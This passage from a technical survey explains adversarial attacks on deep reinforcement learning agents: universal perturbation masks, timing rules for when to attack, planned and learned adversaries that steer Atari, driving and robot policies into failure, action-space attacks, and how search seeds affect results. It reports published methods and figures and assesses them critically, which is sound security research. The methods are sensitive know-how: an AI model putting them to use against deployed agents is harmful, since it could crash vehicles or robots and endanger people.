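Untargeted masks are easier to build, since any change of action counts as success. Tekgul and Marchal build theirs with a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). The attacker starts with an empty mask and goes through the recorded inputs one by one. Whenever the current mask doesn't change the output, the attacker computes the smallest extra perturbation that would change it, adds this to the mask, and clips the mask to the bound. The attacker repeats the pass until the mask changes the output for a large enough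 share of the inputs.

The three observations from the start of this section show how the corrections build up, with ε = 0.1:

- (0.5, 0.8) needs (−0.08, +0.04), which becomes the mask.
- (0.5, 0.75) is still 0.05 short with this mask. The smallest correction is (−0.02, +0.01), and the mask becomes (−0.10, +0.05).
- (0.9, 0.3) is still 1.25 short. The correction (−0.5, +0.25) would take the mask to (−0.6, +0.3), and clipping brings it back to (−0.1, +0.1).

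The last observation is out of reach, but it still pushes the mask to its limit. Without it, the change to x₂ would have been half as large. (In practice each correction goes slightly past the boundary, so that the action really changes.)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built masks from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. With a bound of 10 out of 255, the masks changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These rates were at most two percentage points lower than those for the images used to build the masks. Even a mask built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of unseen images.

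Tekgul and Marchal made two versions for policies, UAP-S and UAP-O. For both, the attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and discards the states in which the choice of action seems to matter little. To identify these states, the attacker applies a softmax to the Q-values and computes the variance of the resulting action probabilities. Four equally likely actions give a variance of 0, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17. The attacker keeps a state if its variance is at least the average for the episode.

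This filter avoids frames where the policy rates its top actions almost equally, since changing the action there does little damage. It also makes the search harder, because the mask usually has to close a wider gap to overturn a strong preference. Xiao and colleagues have some evidence that the filter is worthwhile despite this. In TORCS, masks built from the fifth of frames with the most varied Q-values did more damage than masks built from the fifth with the least varied.

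They also prove that attacking a high-variance frame lowers the return more, but the proof assumes that the wrong action loses more value there. This assumption can fail. For example, Q-values of 10, 10 and 0 vary far more than 5, 3 and 3, but switching the agent from the best action to the second best loses nothing in the first case and 2 in the second. A method that looks for the smallest correction will tend to make this kind of switch.

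Tekgul and Marchal use DeepFool to compute the corrections. They stop when the mask changes the action in 95% of the filtered states, or after a maximum number of passes. The 95% threshold applies to the states used to build the mask, so it doesn't measure success in new episodes.

UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames in a state. According to Tekgul and Marchal, the agents in this study build a new state at every fourth observation, so each frame belongs to only one state and the attacker can add the right pattern when the frame arrives. If the stack moved forward one frame at a time, each frame would pass through all four positions, and a UAP-S attacker would have to change its pattern in the agent's memory. UAP-O avoids this problem by averaging each DeepFool correction over the four frames, so that they all get the same pattern.

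If the gradients for the four frames differ, averaging cancels out part of the correction, so each step covers only part of the distance to the boundary. UAP-O should therefore need more steps, which fits its longer computing time. It also can't exploit anything in the network that responds only to the difference between frames, such as a simple motion detector, because adding the same pattern to two frames leaves their difference unchanged.

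Tekgul and Marchal measured these times in Pong, and the average returns over ten episodes, for DQN agents without any defence:

| Attack | Computation before play | Computation during play | Pong, ε = 0.01 | Freeway, ε = 0.01 | Freeway, ε = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms per state | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW | none | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
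| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per state | −21.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms per state | −21.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms per state | −19.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The fixed masks take about a fiftieth as much time during play as FGSM. FGSM is also fast enough for these games, but in this form it requires write access to the agent's memory.

Every attack ruins the DQN agents at ε = 0.01, so the table does little to show which is strongest, but the attacks differ more at smaller bounds. Across DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, FGSM did the most damage. UAP-S came second in almost every case and cut the return by more than half from ε = 0.004 upwards. UAP-O, OSFW and OSFW(U) were about equal, and UAP-O became effective at about ε = 0.006. Only the PPO agent in Freeway still scored meaningfully at ε = 0.01. The UAP-S and UAP-O masks were smaller than the others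 for the same ε, because their method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the action.

OSFW(U) does surprisingly well for a mask computed in only one step. Like the mask in the workshop study, which had almost no effect at similar values of ε, it uses the sign of an averaged gradient. The two studies used different games and agents, and they also computed the gradient differently. The workshop study computed it for the newest frame only, although a constant mask is soon present in all four stored frames. OSFW(U) uses the gradient for all four, so it also accounts for the mask's effect on the older frames.

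Tekgul and Marchal think that OSFW(U) benefits from the similarity between states in an Atari game. To test this, they applied it to an image classifier, VGG-16, on ImageNet. It fooled the classifier on up to 30% of images, compared with the 78% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported for repeated corrections at the same bound. When inputs vary this much, one averaged step works less well than repeated corrections.

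Fixed masks also work on simulated robots, where the attack searches for a mask that lowers the critic's value. In Walker2d, UAP-S lowered the return more than FGSM perturbations computed for each observation once ε reached 0.12, but FGSM remained more effective in Humanoid. The published algorithm for this case reverses a condition. It corrects the mask only if the mask has already lowered the critic's value by enough, so a search that starts from an empty mask would leave it empty.

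The damage a mask does depends heavily on the task. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) reports tests on robot-arm policies trained by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. One of these policies produces its movements with a diffusion model. In a task called Can, it succeeded in 99% of trials under random noise and in none under a mask built for it. In another task, Lift, the same kind of policy succeeded in 100% of trials under noise and in 97% under a mask. Lift can probably be completed with less accurate movements.

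### Why one shift is enough

Adding the same mask to every observation shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that a CopyCAT mask moves all the observations into a region where the policy chooses one particular action. This describes the effect well but explains little about why the mask works, because if a mask forces an action on 99% of observations, then by definition 99% of the shifted observations lie in that action's region. It is still unclear why such a small shift is enough.

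One mask may work on every observation because the frames of a game are nearly identical. Two frames of Space Invaders share their background and differ in a few small objects, so the observations are close together, and a mask that works on one is likely to work on those near it.

Hussenot and colleagues' ImageNet test is evidence that this can't be the whole answer, because photographs of a thousand kinds of object vary far more than frames of one game. They drew 1,000 images at random, used the CopyCAT procedure on 80 of them to build a mask that makes VGG-16 label any photograph "tiger shark", and tested it on the rest. The mask succeeded on 90% of the images used to build it and on 88.44% of the unseen ones. The small drop shows that its effect was not limited to the 80 images it was built from.

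The test covers one network and one target label, and the description doesn't give the bound or the length of the mask. A large enough mask could succeed by covering the photograph, so the 88% is hard to compare with other results without knowing the mask's size. Classifying separate images also leaves out the main difficulty of a game, where each forced action changes what the agent sees next.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the shape of the boundaries between classes to explain why one mask works on many images. A mask with a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, fooled a network called CaffeNet on 85% of images, compared with 10% for random perturbations of the same length. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a mask would have to be about ten times as long to work as well.

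The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label points straight at the nearest boundary, so comparing these perturbations across images shows how closely the directions are related. On the two-input policy, they are all parallel, so one mask can serve for all of them. On CaffeNet, they were not parallel, but most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of images not used to find them. This is nearly four times the rate for fully random perturbations, but well below the 85% for a mask found by search.

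A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), adds that the boundaries curve the same way along certain directions shared by many images. It proves that small universal perturbations must exist under this condition.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, offer a different explanation, that the network recognizes features in the mask itself. They gave the image classifier VGG19 a photograph alone, a mask alone, and the two added together, and compared its scores for all the classes. With a mask for the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the mask and were almost unrelated to those for the photograph. The network treated the photograph much like background noise, although a person would see mainly the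 photograph in the sum. The effect was weaker for untargeted masks and absent for perturbations made for a single image, which on their own contained little that the network recognized.

The two accounts are compatible, because a pattern that the network recognises against any background is also a direction that leads to the same region from many starting points. All three studies concern image classifiers, and it is less certain that policies behave the same way. But Atari policies have only a few actions and very similar inputs, which should make a shared direction easier to find.

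If a mask works as a recognisable pattern and the background hardly matters, a mask built on unrelated images should work too. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that this holds for classifiers. Their targeted masks built from unrelated images did about as well as masks built from the network's own training data. If policies behave the same way, an attacker with the weights could build CopyCAT's masks without recording the agent. The CopyCAT experiments didn't test this, because they always used recordings of the game.

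## Which action should be forced, and when?

An attacker who can force any action still has to choose which one to force at each step, and at many steps the choice makes no difference. When the ball in Pong is on the far side of the screen, the agent can undo a wrong move long before the ball comes back. CopyCAT takes the actions from a target policy, which the attacker has to supply. Most of the methods described here date from 2017 to 2021, and they differ mainly in how far ahead the attacker looks.

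### Attacking only at the steps that matter

An attacker who perturbs fewer steps is harder to detect. But an episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ different patterns of attacked and untouched steps, far too many to try. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore use a simple rule, which they call the strategically timed attack. At each step, the attacker computes the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions,

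c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s),

and attacks if the gap is at least a threshold β. For a DQN agent, the probabilities come from a softmax over the Q-values. The rule assumes that a well-trained agent has strong preferences only where the choice matters. When the attacker does attack, the Carlini–Wagner method forces the least preferred action, with an ε of 0.007.

Lin and colleagues tested this on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. But the attacker has to tune the threshold β for each DQN agent, because the gap depends on the scale of the rewards. If an agent has two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1, the gap is 0.05. Multiplying every reward by 20 would raise the difference to 2 and the gap to 0.76 without changing what the agent does.

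Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, use the value of the state instead. Their attacker perturbs a frame only if the critic of an A3C agent estimates the value at above 1.4, which suggests that the agent is about to score. In Pong, with FGSM and an ε of 0.001, this attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage than 125 perturbations applied at every tenth frame. But when the attacker reused each evenly spaced perturbation on the next nine frames, the attack was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. This was early evidence that one perturbation can work on several observations.

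Choosing steps by value can give different results from choosing them by preference gap. In Pong, the value is high once the ball has passed the opponent, but the agent's actions no longer affect the point. When the agent is about to miss the ball, the value may be low even though the next move decides the point. The gap therefore seems the better signal, but neither paper compares the two.

The gap can also be a poor guide to when to attack. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the timed attack tended to strike on straight stretches of road in the driving simulator TORCS. The agent earns most of its reward and has strong preferences there, but a wrong turn of the wheel is more dangerous near a corner.

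Their alternative, the critical-point attack, predicts the consequences of an attack before making it. The attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses the model to predict the state M steps later if the agent is left alone, and again for every possible sequence of N forced actions. A hand-written function T measures how much danger the agent is in. For TORCS, it is the car's distance from the middle of the road. The attacker forces a sequence if

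|T(s′ₜ₊ₘ) − T(sₜ₊ₘ)| > Δ,

where s′ is the predicted state with the attack, s the predicted state without it, and Δ a threshold. (Because the rule looks only at the size of the change, it would also approve an attack that brought a car back from the verge.) Trying every sequence is practical only for small N. With six actions there are 36 sequences of two steps, but 7,776 of five.

In TORCS, the attacker compared 200 steering angles for a single step and looked three steps ahead. One forced action was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The timed attack needed about 80 steps, a fifth of the episode, to do as much damage.

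The critical-point attack needed two steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. Sun, Zhang and colleagues give the timed attack's rates as 9.0% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, well below the 25% average that Lin and colleagues reported. The step counts seem to refer to a single point or life rather than a whole game, because six steps are 9.0% of only about 67, and a game of Pong lasts much longer. If so, making the agent lose all 21 points in Pong would take about 42 attacked steps with the critical-point attack, which is still very few.

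### Why the worst action at each step may not give the worst episode

Suppose a delivery robot makes two choices. It first takes corridor A or corridor B, and at the end of the corridor it makes a right or a wrong choice, which determines its reward:

| Corridor | Right choice | Wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | 4 | 2 |

Without an attack, the robot takes corridor A and earns 10. Its Q-values at the entrance are 10 for A and 4 for B, so B is the worst action there. If an attacker forces the worst action at both steps, the robot goes down B and earns 2. If the attacker instead lets the robot enter A and forces only the second choice, its reward is −10.

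The Q-values mislead the attacker because they are calculated as if the robot will act freely after the current step. That is correct if the attacker strikes only once, but it becomes less accurate the more steps the attacker controls. To plan both steps, the attacker has to work backwards from the second. Under attack, corridor A ends in −10 and corridor B in 2, so the attacker should let the robot take A.

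The attacker's best plan also depends on how reliably it can force an action. If forcing the wrong choice succeeds with probability p, the robot can expect 10 − 20p in corridor A and 4 − 2p in corridor B. Corridor A is worse for the robot only if p is above 1/3. An attacker with a lower success rate does more damage by forcing the worst action at each step.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues use small examples like this one to prove that four common rules can miss the most damaging attack. The rules are to make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, lower the expected Q-value, and change the action probabilities as much as possible.

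*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a grid where the routes to the reward and to the penalty pass through the same square and both turn right there. An attack that always steers the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to turn right, and so less likely to reach the penalty.

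### Planning a route to a chosen state

An attacker who knows which state would be harmful can plan a route to it. Lin and colleagues call their version the enchanting attack. The attacker picks a target state, for example one in which a car hits an obstacle, and tries to bring the agent there in H steps. A video-prediction network predicts the frame that a given sequence of actions would lead to, and the attacker searches for a good sequence as follows:

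1. Sample 2,000 action sequences of length H.
2. Predict the final frame for each sequence, and rank the sequences by the Euclidean distance between that frame and the target.
3. Keep the best 400 and count how often each action occurs at each position. If 300 of them start with "up", the next round samples "up" as the first action with probability 0.75.
4. Repeat this for five rounds and take the best sequence.

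This procedure, the cross-entropy method, examines 10,000 of the roughly 10³¹ sequences possible with six available actions at each of 40 steps. The attacker then forces only the first action of the plan and plans again from the resulting state. If the prediction was wrong or the agent took a different action, the new plan corrects for it. However, repeating the search at every step takes a lot of computation and is probably too slow for a game running at normal speed.

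To avoid choosing target states by hand, Lin and colleagues let the agent play to one of ten points in the game, then took H random actions and used the resulting state as the target. They ran the attack from the point where the random actions had begun. For H below 40, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the network predicts frames less accurately.

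These targets may have been fairly easy to reach. Random moves tend to cancel out, so many targets were probably near the starting point. Lin and colleagues also measured success by the distance between whole frames, which can be small just because the backgrounds match. They don't report how often an agent would have ended up close enough to the target without an attack, which is the baseline to subtract from the 70%.

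### Learning the adversary

Planning requires a model that predicts what the environment will do. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid this by treating the attack as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The attacker is now a second agent, the adversary. At each step it sees the true state s and chooses a false state s̄, within ε of s, to show to the policy. The next state s′ then has the probability

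P̄(s′|s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a|s̄) · P(s′|s, a).

The policy picks its action from the false state, but the environment applies that action to the true state. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, the adversary maximises its own return by minimising the agent's return over the whole episode. The adversary can also have a different aim, such as making a machine use as much energy as possible. Standard algorithms can train the adversary without access to the policy's weights, as long as the adversary can observe the states and rewards.

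Choosing a whole state is difficult for the adversary because, for an Atari agent, a state consists of 28,224 numbers. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the problem to four numbers, which give the positions of the ball and the two paddles. At each step, their adversary could change one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, it lowered the agent's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. The attack changes only a few pixels, and the false frame looks like an ordinary moment of the game. But someone has to know which features matter, and that is much harder for a street scene than for Pong.

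Simulated robots have far fewer inputs, so an adversary can learn to perturb all of them directly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a network that outputs a change to each input, and clipped those changes to the norm bound. This method is now known as SA-RL. Earlier attacks could make a robot stop moving, but SA-RL made some robots run backwards, which earns a negative reward.

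Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained an adversary, which they call the antagonist. It decides whether to attack at the current step and which action to force, and the Carlini–Wagner method then computes the perturbation. With a cap on the number of attacks per episode, the antagonist needed to attack at three steps in Pong and Breakout. On simulated robots, it needed between one step for Hopper and five for HalfCheetah to reduce the reward significantly. Unlike the critical-point attack, it needs no hand-written measure of danger.

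PA-AD, a method by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way but attacks at every step. A "director" trained by reinforcement learning chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and an "actor" that involves no learning computes the perturbation from the policy's gradients.

If the agent always takes its top-rated action, the director picks a target action. If the agent draws its actions at random from a distribution, the director gives a direction, which is a list of numbers, one per action, that sum to zero. For example, (1, −0.5, −0.5) means raising the first action's probability and lowering the other two by equal amounts. The actor then tries to move the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always goes as far as the norm bound allows, so considering only such attacks does not weaken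 the best attack available.

The director for an Atari game chooses among at most 18 actions, while SA-RL has to choose a value for every pixel. This made a large difference when both had the same number of training steps. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes for DQN agents:

| Game (ε) | No attack | Make best action less likely, with momentum | Force action with lowest Q-value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
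| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong (0.0002) | 21 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing (0.001) | 96 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner (0.0005) | 46,278 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway (0.0003) | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest (0.0005) | 10,650 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The comparison between PA-AD and the lowest-Q attack is the most informative about the choice of action, because both try to force a particular one. PA-AD does better because its director chooses better targets, not because it constructs perturbations more carefully, since it takes only one gradient step for each perturbation and the lowest-Q attack takes ten. Some of these targets may be better because they do more harm later in the episode, and others because the agent is easier to push towards them. The director learns from what the agent does, so it takes both into account, and the results can't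 show how much each contributes.

In Seaquest, the advantage over the simpler untargeted attack is negligible. The values of ε are also so small that in Pong no pixel changes by more than about a twentieth of a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would remove this perturbation too. The director also needs a lot of training against the agent. It trained for 5 million frames, almost as many as the 6 million used to train the DQN agents.

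On simulated robots, SA-RL does much better. These are average returns over 50 episodes for PPO agents, and the newly trained critic is the attack that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2020:

| Robot (ε) | Inputs | No attack | Largest action difference | Newly trained critic | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (0.075) | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
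| Walker2d (0.05) | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's lead is largest on Ant, which has the most inputs, while SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah. PA-AD also has the advantage of using the policy's weights, which SA-RL doesn't need. For SA-RL and the critic attack, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return from several training settings, which favours these two over attacks with nothing to tune. Small differences may not mean much. In the 2020 paper, the critic attack reduced Walker2d's return to 914, below SA-RL's 1,086 here.

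SA-RL and PA-AD find the optimal attack, meaning the most damaging one possible, only if training solves the adversary's learning problem perfectly. It rarely does, so the agent's worst-case return may be lower than the returns in these tables. STAR, the 2025 attack on the Aliengo robot, also combines learning with gradients.

### Forcing the agent to imitate another policy

Qiaoben and colleagues completely separate choosing which actions to force from computing the perturbations that force them. The attacker first trains a "deceptive" policy in the environment to earn as little reward as possible, without involving the agent under attack. Then, at each step, the attacker computes a perturbation that brings the agent's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy, as measured by the KL divergence.

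In the robot example, the deceptive policy would take corridor A and then make the wrong choice, so it would find the route that the step-by-step rule misses. According to Qiaoben and colleagues, the difference arises because earlier targeted attacks assume that the attacked agent will keep performing about as well as before, whereas a deceptive policy assumes that the agent will do about as badly as the worst possible agent. The second assumption holds only if the attacker can force most actions. This fits their theoretical result, which gives the method a better guarantee than other attacks only at an appropriate noise level.

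They report the lowest returns in the vast majority of the Atari games and robot tasks tested, with much less computation than learned adversaries need. This is plausible, since training the deceptive policy to play badly is an ordinary learning problem, and the attacker can reuse that policy against any agent in the same environment. The drawback is that the policy doesn't account for which actions the attacker can force on a particular agent.

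An earlier experiment suggests how much this can matter. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave Pong agents the new goal of hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's side. They placed a second network in front of the agent's own to compute a perturbation from each state. They then trained the two networks as a single DQN agent with the new goal but kept the original network's weights fixed, so the second network had to learn perturbations that made the agent pursue that goal. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 2.82 for the four frames together, a typical change of about four grey levels per pixel. This is visible but wouldn't trouble a human player.

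The unattacked agents hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a side effect of trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from the start to do so.

For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues trained a separate policy for the new goal and used one-step FGSM to force its actions on the agent. They tried this on two groups of agents:

| Agents under attack | Actions forced by FGSM | Result compared with the trained network |
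| --- | --- | --- |
| Five trained by Tretschk and colleagues | 86–95% | about the same |
| Three released by OpenAI | 49–61% | much worse |

Imitating a separate policy worked as well as training a network against the agent when FGSM could force most actions. Imitation failed when FGSM could force only about half, although the trained network still succeeded. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because a method with several gradient steps would probably have forced more actions on the OpenAI agents.

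### Changing the action itself

An attacker with access to the signals that a controller sends to its motors can change the action directly. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary that adds a perturbation δₜ to the agent's action aₜ, so that the environment receives aₜ + δₜ. They tested it on two simulated robots that drive to a given goal. The adversary is rewarded for bringing the robot closer to a different goal and penalised when the robot reaches the original one. The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights, but has to train the adversary on a copy of the agent or a surrogate.

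An agent whose actions are perturbed still sees the true state, so it can correct for the attack. If a perturbation pushes the robot to the left, the agent notices at the next step and steers back to the right. An agent given false observations can't correct itself this way, so perturbing actions may be harder than deceiving the agent. The corrections help less as δ grows, and an attacker who could add any amount would fully control the robot.

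Lee and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps, with a new pair of goals each time the robot reached one. They also varied what the adversary could see. One version saw only the agent's actions and the distance to the adversary's goal, while the other also saw everything the agent saw. These are the average numbers of goals reached per episode, with the two goals at least 0.5 apart:

| Robot | What the adversary sees | Adversary's goal | Original goal |
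| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | actions and distance | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Point | actions, distance and full state | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Car | actions and distance | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Car | actions, distance and full state | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The adversary with less information did better on average on both robots. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agent's actions already contain the information the adversary needs and that the extra inputs act as noise during training. But each average covers only five training runs with widely varying results. On the point robot, four of five runs succeeded with the smaller set of inputs, compared with two of five with the larger set, so chance could account for much of the difference.

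Lee and colleagues trained 15 more car agents, each with its own adversary, to find out why some agents resisted. The agents that most often used the largest or smallest possible action were the hardest to steer. By contrast, Russo and Proutiere had found that policies whose actions change smoothly with the state held up better against attacks on observations. An agent that switches abruptly between full left and full right may therefore resist interference with its motors but still be easy to mislead through its camera.

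## How much does the starting point of the search matter?

An attacker who runs the same search twice often gets two different perturbations. Some attackers rely on this variation. For example, the black-box version of CopyCAT uses 100 seeds per action, and FLARE draws random subsets of states. Others start each search from the previous solution, which saves time but makes the results more alike.

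### Why two runs end in different places

Suppose a robot's policy has one input x and outputs the action 3x + 10x². The robot is at x = 0, where the action is 0, and the attacker wants to change the action as much as possible by shifting x by at most ε = 0.1. Raising x to 0.1 changes the action to 0.4, and lowering x to −0.1 changes it to −0.2. A search that starts slightly above zero ends at 0.1, and one that starts slightly below ends at −0.1. Both are local optima because no small step within the limit improves on either. The second changes the action only half as much, but an attacker who ran only that search couldn't tell.

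A deep network with thousands of inputs can have many local optima. Zhang and colleagues, who designed several of the attacks on simulated robots, warn that the optimum a search finds can be much worse than the best one.

Training by reinforcement learning may make the starting point matter more. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that in models trained this way, the attack gradient changes direction much more from one PGD step to the next. Two searches that start close together could therefore diverge more easily. But the analysis covers single labelled examples, so the result may not apply to agents acting over an episode.

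Searches for a fixed mask also vary with the data. CopyCAT processes its 10,000 observations eight at a time, so their order affects which ones shape the mask first. A new recording of the agent would also contain different states. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the effect of order alone by building five masks for one image classifier from the same photographs, shuffled differently each time. The normalised inner product of any two masks was at most 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

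A search with no randomness gives the same result every time, so repeating it gains nothing. Zhang and colleagues' attack on DQN agents is deterministic in this way. It starts at the unperturbed state and takes K steps of size ε/K. Starting there works because the attack's loss, the cross-entropy for the agent's preferred action, normally has a nonzero gradient at that state.

### An attack that can't start from zero

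The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs a random start. This is Zhang and colleagues' attack that ignores value and changes the robot's action as much as possible. It maximises the KL divergence between the action distributions with and without the perturbation η. For a Gaussian policy whose spread Σ doesn't depend on the state, this is

D(η) = ½ (μ(s + η) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s + η) − μ(s)),

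where μ is the mean action. As with DAPGD, the gradient is zero at η = 0, where the two distributions are identical and D has its smallest possible value. A search that starts there never moves.

With the policy from the example and a spread of 1, the divergence is D(η) = ½(3η + 10η²)², and its gradient is (3η + 10η²)(3 + 20η). The gradient is zero at η = 0, positive just above it and negative just below. Any small nudge away from zero therefore starts the search, but a positive nudge leads to D = 0.08 and a negative one to only 0.02.

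MAD shares this problem with other attacks that maximise the difference between a network's outputs on the original and perturbed inputs, for which Schott and colleagues give a general form. If the measure of difference is smooth, its gradient is always zero at the original input.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the gradient at every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With a limit on each input, the update is

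sₖ₊₁ = clip(sₖ + α · sign(∇D(sₖ) + c·ξₖ)),

where α is the step size, ξₖ is fresh Gaussian noise and c sets its strength. At the first step the gradient is zero, so only the noise determines the sign, and every input moves up or down by the full α at random. The attack nominally starts from the unperturbed state, but after one step it is in the same position as an attack with a random start. Noise in later steps can also move the search out of a shallow local optimum.

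*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses MAD with the same noisy search, but ends the search early if a step barely changes either the state or the critic's value for the resulting action. Without noise, the first step would change nothing, so this rule would end every search there.

The published description of an attack may leave out the starting noise. In *CIVA*, the pseudocode for MAD starts the perturbation at exactly zero and adds no noise, so the perturbation should stay at zero. Yet MAD lowered an agent's average score in Pong from 21 to 7 in the tests, so the perturbation must have moved away from zero. Rounding errors might be enough to cause this, because taking the sign turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. The agent also draws part of its internal state at random, which could make the two distributions that MAD compares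 differ before the attacker changes anything.

### What restarts buy

If one run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.05, ten independent runs have a 40% chance of at least one success, 59 runs have a 95% chance, and 100 runs have a 99.4% chance. On average, five of the 100 runs succeed. If p = 0.001, 100 runs have less than a 10% chance of at least one success, so restarts help most when good starting points are uncommon but not extremely rare.

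Real runs are less independent than this, because they share the policy, the norm bound and often the recorded states. Suppose that for half of the actions an attacker might want to force, each run succeeds with probability 0.1, and for the other half no mask within the bound works. The average success rate is still 0.05, but at least one of 100 runs succeeds for only about half of the actions. For the other half, more seeds would not help, and the attacker needs a larger bound or a different method.

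Even when a good perturbation exists, different runs may keep finding similar ones. *CIVA* provides indirect evidence for this. Its attacker computed 600 perturbations of 12,288 values each, for different frames, and 32 directions accounted for over 95% of their total squared length. In a simulated walking task, an attack restricted to these directions reduced the return by 26%, compared with 7% for one restricted to 32 random directions. This suggests that effective perturbations lie in a small part of the space, where many searches are likely to end up. However, the test doesn't measure how similar restarts are, because the perturbations came from different frames rather than repeated runs on one frame.

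This is compatible with the nearly perpendicular masks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, since a 32-dimensional space has room for 32 perpendicular directions. Restarts can therefore produce masks that look unrelated but exploit the same few weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses may be common to several games, because Korkmaz found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* that the directions to which Atari policies are most sensitive are correlated across games.

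### How far apart can seeds be?

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the seed makes a very large difference. The attack targets image classifiers, not policies, and the attacker sees only the classifier's predicted label. The attacker starts with an altered image that already fools the classifier, then restores as many values as possible to the original while still fooling it. A small network called the planner chooses among seven ways of selecting the values to restore, and it normally learns from experience during the attack.

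Zhou and colleagues also tested five untrained planners with different random initial weights. The median number of colour values still changed at the end was 217.5, with a spread of 169.3 across seeds, but the best seed reached 29. The images are 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 with three colour values per pixel, so 217.5 values are about 7% of an image and 29 are just under 1%.

The seeds here set the planner's weights, not the starting image, so this doesn't directly test where a search for a perturbation should begin. The spread probably arises from an untrained planner's arbitrary but fixed preferences. A planner restricted to methods that use the results of earlier restorations left a median of 28 values changed, while one restricted to a method that restores the largest changes first left 301. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that a lucky seed produces a planner that prefers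 a useful method.

Zhou and colleagues' planner reached a median of 24.5 when it kept learning from one image to the next. When they erased its experience before each image, the median rose to 122.5, so most of the benefit came from what it had learned on earlier images. If they had reported only their best untrained seed, training would have seemed almost unnecessary.

### Starting from the previous frame

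An attacker can also start the search from a previous solution, which is known as a warm start. This works well in games because consecutive frames are similar.

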